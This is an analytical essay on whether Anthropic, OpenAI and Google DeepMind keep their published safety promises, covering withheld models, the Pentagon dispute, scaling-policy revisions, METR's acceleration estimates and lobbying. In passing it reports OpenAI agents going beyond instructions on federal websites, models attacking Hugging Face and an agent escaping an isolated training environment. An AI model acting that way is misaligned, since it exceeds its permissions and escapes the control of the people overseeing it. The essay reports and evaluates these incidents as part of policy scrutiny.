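Dario Amodei believes a careful company does more good by building the most powerful models than by staying out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that rivals can adopt the safety techniques such a company publishes, that good practices attract talented people and so push competitors to match them, and that detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Safety researchers also need strong models to study. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), compared aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

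His most concrete evidence comes from recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company's influence, and his example does not name the practice.

Critics reply that another strong competitor speeds everyone up, because rivals train their next models sooner and investors give them more money to do it. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His argument also assumes that careful engineering can make very powerful AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the technical problem is much harder than Anthropic thinks, good practices will not make such AI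 safe, and the main effect of Anthropic's competing will be to leave everyone less time.

OpenAI justifies building powerful AI by saying that the future is safer if power is widely distributed and many people can help society build up its defences. Unlike Amodei's argument for leading the field, this is a reason to release models widely.

An example with invented numbers shows how close the balance could be. Suppose the industry would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist. Copying its practices cuts the risk by a quarter, but the extra competition raises it by a fifth:

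10% × 0.75 × 1.2 = 9%

Anthropic would have made the world slightly safer. If the competition instead raised the risk by two-fifths, to 10.5%, the world would have been safer without Anthropic.

Nobody can rerun history to find the real numbers, but some evidence would help. It would favour Amodei if rivals adopted expensive precautions soon after Anthropic did and had no other reason to, and his critics if rivals released models earlier in response to Anthropic's releases. Outsiders can most easily check whether Anthropic gives something up when being cautious conflicts with staying ahead.

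Accepting delay or loss for safety can be a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because a company without that commitment would not do it. How strong the evidence is depends on how much delay or loss the company expected, what it gained in return and whether it had another reason to act.

### Withheld and restricted models

#### Anthropic's first chatbot

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company said in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 statement, that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

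In hindsight, Anthropic gave up an enormous opportunity by waiting, because ChatGPT made OpenAI famous and gave it a long lead with consumers. Anthropic gained little at the time beyond goodwill. But ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic's founders probably did not know how much they were giving up. Their company was also young, with few staff and little computing power to serve the public. The delay is good evidence that they worried about starting a race, but weaker evidence that they would knowingly sacrifice a fortune.

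#### The Mythos models

By April 2026, Anthropic was much richer and knew how much a leading model could earn, but it did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By November, it was selling two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 had strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and was available to anyone, while organisations in those fields had to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

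Anthropic lost sales of its best model, Mythos, but it gained prestige and close relationships with large technology companies. The programme also helped it court the US government. Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve such a large model to everyone, and a wave of crimes committed with Mythos would have damaged the company badly. Safety still seems to have been a major reason for restricting access, because the restrictions closely matched the danger.

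Amodei included the Mythos delay in a list of choices he said were commercially costly and good for safety. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine actions he thought conflicted with Anthropic's call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and agreed that Anthropic had paid substantial costs, but thought other considerations had forced its choice in several cases.

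Two other items on Amodei's list show how motives mix:

- **Biology safeguards.** Anthropic's filters are strict enough to put off some legitimate researchers. Amodei says the company adopted them after worrying results in trials of whether its models could help people make biological weapons, and has blocked possible attempts. But an attack traced to Claude could ruin Anthropic, so even a selfish company would want some protection.
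- **Sales to Chinese companies.** Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China, which Amodei has said cost it several hundred million dollars. The refusal also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Claude's answers.

A company that restricts a model's release can still use the model itself, as Peter Wildeford points out in remarks quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He notes that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and can run them on vastly more computing power. Holding back Mythos therefore protected the public from misuse but did little to slow Anthropic's research.

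#### Delays at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI lost very little from its best-known early delay. In February 2019, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the delay did not reduce its sales. Some researchers thought its warning about misuse was mainly publicity.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were more serious, because they stopped training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. It had also paused in July, after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that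 it expected to pause again.

OpenAI later linked the September pause to an agent that had escaped from an isolated training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This is probably true, but OpenAI also had to find the fault, reassure customers and calm lawmakers, and a company with no special concern for safety might have paused for those reasons. OpenAI still responded much better than in June, when its staff noticed suspicious activity and let the tests continue.

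Google may have lost more through caution than either company. It announced the chatbot LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the general public, partly because of concerns about safety and Google's reputation. Two of LaMDA's leading developers left after failing to persuade Google to launch it. DeepMind also kept its chatbot, Sparrow, as a research project in 2022. Google did not launch a public competitor to ChatGPT until March 2023.

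Google had another reason to wait, because a chatbot that gave wrong answers or replaced ordinary searches could have hurt its advertising business. Its delay still shows that a conventional company can hold back a valuable model for longer than a safety-focused one, and that a competitor can easily end that restraint.

### The Defense Department dispute

In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, the department demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

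On February 27, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the designation.

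The contract's full value was only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion, although Anthropic was a smaller company when it refused. The designation was a much greater threat because it could push military contractors to drop Claude. Anthropic told the court it might lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. In October, it still included the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

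The refusal also brought benefits. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and employees of rival companies publicly supported Anthropic. Its leaders may have expected the government to compromise, and they might have lost staff if they had given in. But they knew about the threatened penalties before they refused and could not have counted on the public's sympathy, so the dispute is Anthropic's clearest costly signal.

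Amodei's objections reflected somewhat more than a concern for safety. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a safety concern, but he objected to mass surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds. He was also willing to continue other military work.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the breakdown. It accepted use for lawful purposes, subject to the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that it cited when Caitlin Kalinowski resigned. If those protections hold, OpenAI obtained much the same limits without a dispute. Critics doubted the protections would hold because the agreement relied heavily on existing law, which the government can change or interpret loosely.

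Google's record is a reason to wait before treating any refusal as permanent. After employees protested in 2018, Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage expire and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

### From following the frontier to leading it

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Some people remember a broader assurance. The writer Gwern Branwen said he came away from a 2022 conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, also recalled a commitment not to launch a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier.

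Anthropic did not publish a formal promise of this kind, and people can misremember private conversations. But the recollections fit its decision to hold back the first Claude. Its policy had changed by March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than rival models on many standard tests.

Amodei now thinks that Anthropic can best raise the industry's standards by leading the field. According to Calvin's list, the company has said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled that episode better. He had a respectable reason to reconsider the earlier policy of holding back, which would have done less to delay the race once ChatGPT had started it. But the new policy was also much more profitable.

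#### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined private data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurements behind this judgement:

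| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models on its combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

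Doubling overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one unit, better methods must contribute three to double the total:

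1 + 3 = 4

Methods therefore have to improve three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not automatically give them more. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments are equally important, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods:

3² = 9

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and gets roughly ten, though she considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

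The estimates give some support to critics of building at the frontier. In May, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be speeding up the field, but thought it was too early to tell. METR's later data make a real acceleration more likely, but they don't show how much of it would have happened without Anthropic, because OpenAI was also using AI to improve AI. The lower figure for all developers is ambiguous too, because METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities and so exaggerated its later progress.

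#### What Anthropic disclosed about the acceleration

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution if the methods are dangerous, but a company protecting trade secrets would have done the same. Anthropic still deserves credit for giving METR access that METR called unprecedented, and for letting METR disclose that evidence had been withheld.

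Anthropic's public account was less frank than its private one. In August, it wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

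The difference mattered because a twofold speed-up is a warning threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on dangerous capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

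### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

In the S-1 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic described automated AI research as central to its business. Mowshowitz interprets the core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. By November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

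According to Mowshowitz, the filing also shows that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any further restraint to cover the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had defended a similar position in February, when Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause. According to the newsletter Memorandum, he argued that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would be left in front and the world would be no safer.

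Kaplan may be right, but the same argument could be made at almost any level of danger, as long as a rival is close behind. Amodei does set a limit, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition would be hard to meet, because Anthropic's leaders founded the company on the opposite belief.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing on June 1, 2026, and three days later recommended that the world preserve the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Anthropic gave up little by asking for this option, but doing so publicly while trying to attract investors was somewhat risky.

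Another explanation is that warnings help to sell the company. The State of AI called existential risk an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic because it marked the company out as the responsible one. According to the website, a prospectus is different because a company can face legal liability for what it tells investors. But that liability also encourages companies to warn about as many risks as possible, because it is harder for investors to sue over a risk they knew about. The length of Anthropic's risk factors reflects legal caution as well as candor. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of them in the company's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

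### The proposals to pace AI development

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, citing AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that several rivals supported him. Amodei outlined legislation in November, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with their own proposal on November 30.

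| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to limit | How quickly AI helps build stronger AI | How far AI's abilities exceed people's |
| Condition for going further | Risk assessment, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold |
| Who checks | Evaluators inside each company, with government power to block risky training | Not specified |
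| What the company has done alone | Begun admitting embedded evaluators | Paused training after incidents; published scores on its proposed measure |

Amodei's plan is more detailed and includes a way to catch cheating. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's could see whether a company was ignoring its own rules, and Anthropic promised to admit them whether or not other companies did. METR's embarrassing findings about the August report show that this was a real concession, but admitting evaluators does not require Anthropic to slow down.

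OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

They proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A score of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, and lower is better.

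This gives companies a common measure, but a model can become more dangerous without getting better at predicting text. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but warned that companies could game the measure. He also said it would push them toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results. One of Paul Christiano's two main concerns stems from such training, so a badly chosen limit could increase the danger.

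Both proposals ask others to slow down too, so they are weak evidence that either company would accept a loss for safety. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two companies also had reason to doubt that anyone would agree soon, since Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

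#### Is it regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. The term describes companies shaping rules for their own benefit, often by putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related objection from the opposite political direction. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not think a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares should set the race's speed.

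The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on progress could keep the current leaders ahead, and large companies can most easily afford audits and compliance staff. Agreements between competitors to slow down can also harm customers, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

But a limit on AI that builds AI would most restrict the companies furthest along, including Anthropic, whose business plan depends on that research. The charge is therefore more convincing as an argument for independent rule-makers than as proof that the proposals are insincere. Legislators could adopt the useful parts of the proposals without letting the companies decide the details.

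### Lobbying and political money

California's SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Anthropic first asked for major changes, including removing the state's power to act before a company had caused serious harm and dropping a proposed new regulator. After legislators accepted several changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

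OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it could drive companies away and that the federal government should handle the issue. Google and Meta objected too. Elon Musk supported it, even though it would have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Anthropic was more supportive of the bill than OpenAI or Google, but its first request would have weakened a protection that was important because no company could repay the damage from a catastrophe. Musk's support also shows why a company's conduct should not be judged by its position on a single bill.

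Anthropic endorsed California's narrower SB 53 shortly before Newsom signed it in 2025. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version and that its support was politically dangerous at the time. But the law mostly required transparency practices that Anthropic already followed, so complying required little change. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

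At the federal level, Anthropic's record is harder to defend. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

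Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have displaced so much state law, he was not convinced it was better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The draft was an odd proposal from a company that had just asked for a slowdown, since a model could be released before anyone had time to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent.

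The companies' leaders differ more clearly in their political spending. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

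Anthropic could easily afford the $20 million donation. At its third-quarter rate, it takes in that much in less than three hours, though it was smaller when it donated. The larger risk was angering an administration that was already threatening its business. Brockman's position is harder to interpret, because he funded opponents of state regulation and later co-wrote a call for strict limits on superintelligence. The two could be consistent if he wants national or international rules instead of state ones, but until such rules exist, weakening state laws leaves AI companies with fewer limits.

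## Have the companies kept their published safety promises?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept many of the specific promises in their safety frameworks, their published rules on dangerous capabilities. The promise that could put them at the greatest disadvantage is to stop when safeguards are not ready, and all three frameworks now allow them to relax it if rivals are less careful.

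### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, sets a limit called the capability threshold, and tests new models for that capability. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must hold it back until particular safeguards are ready.

Anthropic went through these steps before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. In one test, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those who could use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

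Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. Its policy then required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) before the model could be released. These included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are AI systems that scan requests and answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic had the safeguards ready and released Opus 4. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, because it could not rule out that the product would help a novice build a biological weapon.

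Launching a safeguard is easier than keeping it running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. As a result, the company raised its estimate of the past risk from chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". The gap lasted for most of the time since Anthropic introduced ASL-3, less than 15 months before the disclosure. Its length does not show how many people could have exploited it. Outsiders would not have known about the gap if Anthropic had kept quiet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of Anthropic's revelations alarming but came away with a slightly better opinion of the company, partly because it did not have to publish them.

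### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

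That promise already had an exception. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

The policy has had nine versions in less than three years. The table follows the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and omits versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mainly reworded thresholds.

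| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
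| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause depends on competitors; regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see fully unredacted risk reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | Mixed |

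Anthropic's current promise to delay covers "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, and applies in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

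Neither condition applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it has not promised to. A company would be under the most pressure to cut corners when it is in a close race with a careless rival.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

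The other two reasons concern governments. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act, but US politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Also, no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND thought that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the levels.

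Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the change in a personal post. He argued that rigid promises could distort a company's priorities, because staff had to do the work the policy required even if other work would reduce the risk more. He also argued that they could distort its judgement, because a company that must halt when it finds a risk unacceptable has a strong incentive to find it acceptable. That incentive is a good argument against letting a company assess itself, and a reason to be more sceptical of the reassuring assessments Anthropic published under the old rules.

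#### The critics' case

In a criticism that Mowshowitz reproduced, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the new version abandons Anthropic's promise to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he understood the change but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

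The timing of the changes supports the critics. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its policy's threshold for automated research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. The earlier change to version 2.2 came eight days before the ASL-3 security rules took effect with Opus 4. Anthropic's stated reason was that an insider stealing the model was not central to the dangers those rules addressed. That may be right, but a company about to miss its own standard would have made the same change.

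Anthropic's reasons justify new tests better than they justify a weaker duty to stop. It was already handling vague thresholds sensibly by treating a model as dangerous when in doubt. It could also have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might be less careful. For more than two years, the promise helped Anthropic attract staff and influence lawmakers while demanding little of it, and the company withdrew the promise before it could become very burdensome. However, Anthropic made the change openly and explained it at length, which is much better than keeping a published promise it no longer intended to honour.

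### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It promised to sell only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and to stop developing any model that remained critical.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework kept two capability thresholds. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category under the framework and said it would address persuasion through other policies.

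OpenAI also added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

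Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" and calls for tests frequent enough to give warning before a model reaches one. The February 2025 version describes safety as a problem for the whole industry and says Google's adoption of the rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This escape clause is broader than OpenAI's because it lists no conditions that Google must meet first. A third version, published in September 2025, added harmful manipulation and AI that interferes with people's ability to direct it or shut it down to the risks it covers.

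| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 update | Google DeepMind, third version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
| If safeguards are missing | Delay promised only for highly capable models and only in some competitive situations | No release at "High"; safeguards during development at "Critical" | No release until an internal review finds the risk acceptable |
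| If rivals are less careful | No promise to stop | May adjust its requirements, with public notice | May not follow the framework |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone he designates | Google's internal review bodies |

Stokel-Walker still treated the 2025 update as OpenAI's current framework in November 2026. OpenAI's written promise not to release a dangerous model is now firmer than Anthropic's, even without counting the Safety and Security Committee's power to intervene, but Anthropic promises more detailed public reports on its risks.

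### Promises and conduct

#### Computing power for Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to getting that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the pledge.

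The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 and not a fifth of what it would have later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power when it made the promise. It then owed the team 20 units, or five a year. If its supply doubled every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year, and the team's portion would be:

5 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.6%

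OpenAI failed to deliver even this modest amount while the team existed, which is the clearest broken promise in its record. It could argue that the four years have not ended and that safety work elsewhere in the company counts, but it has published no account that would let anyone check.

#### Late and missing system cards

At the White House in July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other companies promised to publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new model. A system card normally fulfils this promise. It is most useful on the day of release, before millions of people start using the model. Some cards arrived late in 2025:

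| Model | Public release | System or model card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model, which is a reasonable interpretation of the promise. Google called its early release experimental, but the public could already use the model. xAI had not joined the 2023 agreement. Anthropic published its card for Opus 4 on the day of release. A three-week delay probably did no harm in these cases, but outsiders have little reason to trust companies with difficult commitments when they miss a deadline that is easy to meet.

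#### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The main US companies published something by the deadline, but xAI produced only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but took six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google said it was honouring the commitments. They require transparency but set no deadline for reports on individual models, so Google may have acted against their purpose without violating their terms.

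Anthropic's 2026 policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The company recommends safeguards that it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The Seoul commitments made no exception for competition, and most readers in 2024 would have expected them to hold when a rival was close. Anthropic could satisfy the wording by arguing that the commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and that its recommendations for the industry are not its own thresholds.

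#### Anthropic's reported lapses

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created at most minimal risk.

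Anthropic's three-day delay in testing was trivial, and reporting it was a good sign. Weak tests are more serious, because they can underestimate a model's ability and make it appear safely below a threshold. Anthropic responded to the delay by doubling the interval between rounds of testing to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. It also replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. Both changes have a sensible technical explanation, but they also made the rules easier to comply with.

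Anthropic has met some of its newer goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it promised to build an internal system at least as good at getting past its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. It finished in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was difficult and useful, and the company had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching it. But Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself.

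### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research has provided the hardest test of its policy so far. One way to cross it is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for progress to double, largely because of AI. The policy gives an example. If computing power and better methods each normally make models three times as effective in a year, the usual gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A doubled rate packs two such years into one:

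9 × 9 = 81 times

Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. On July 8, 2026, version 3.4 clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was dramatically speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down just as much.

The cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, came one week later. METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold, and concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. It thought that describing the speed-up as roughly twofold would have been more informative than describing it as less than twofold.

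The evidence was mixed. Brinsa notes that Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it looked as if the company had already crossed it, based on the November evidence. Anthropic's public report was therefore misleading about how close the call was, but not clearly wrong about whether it had crossed the threshold.

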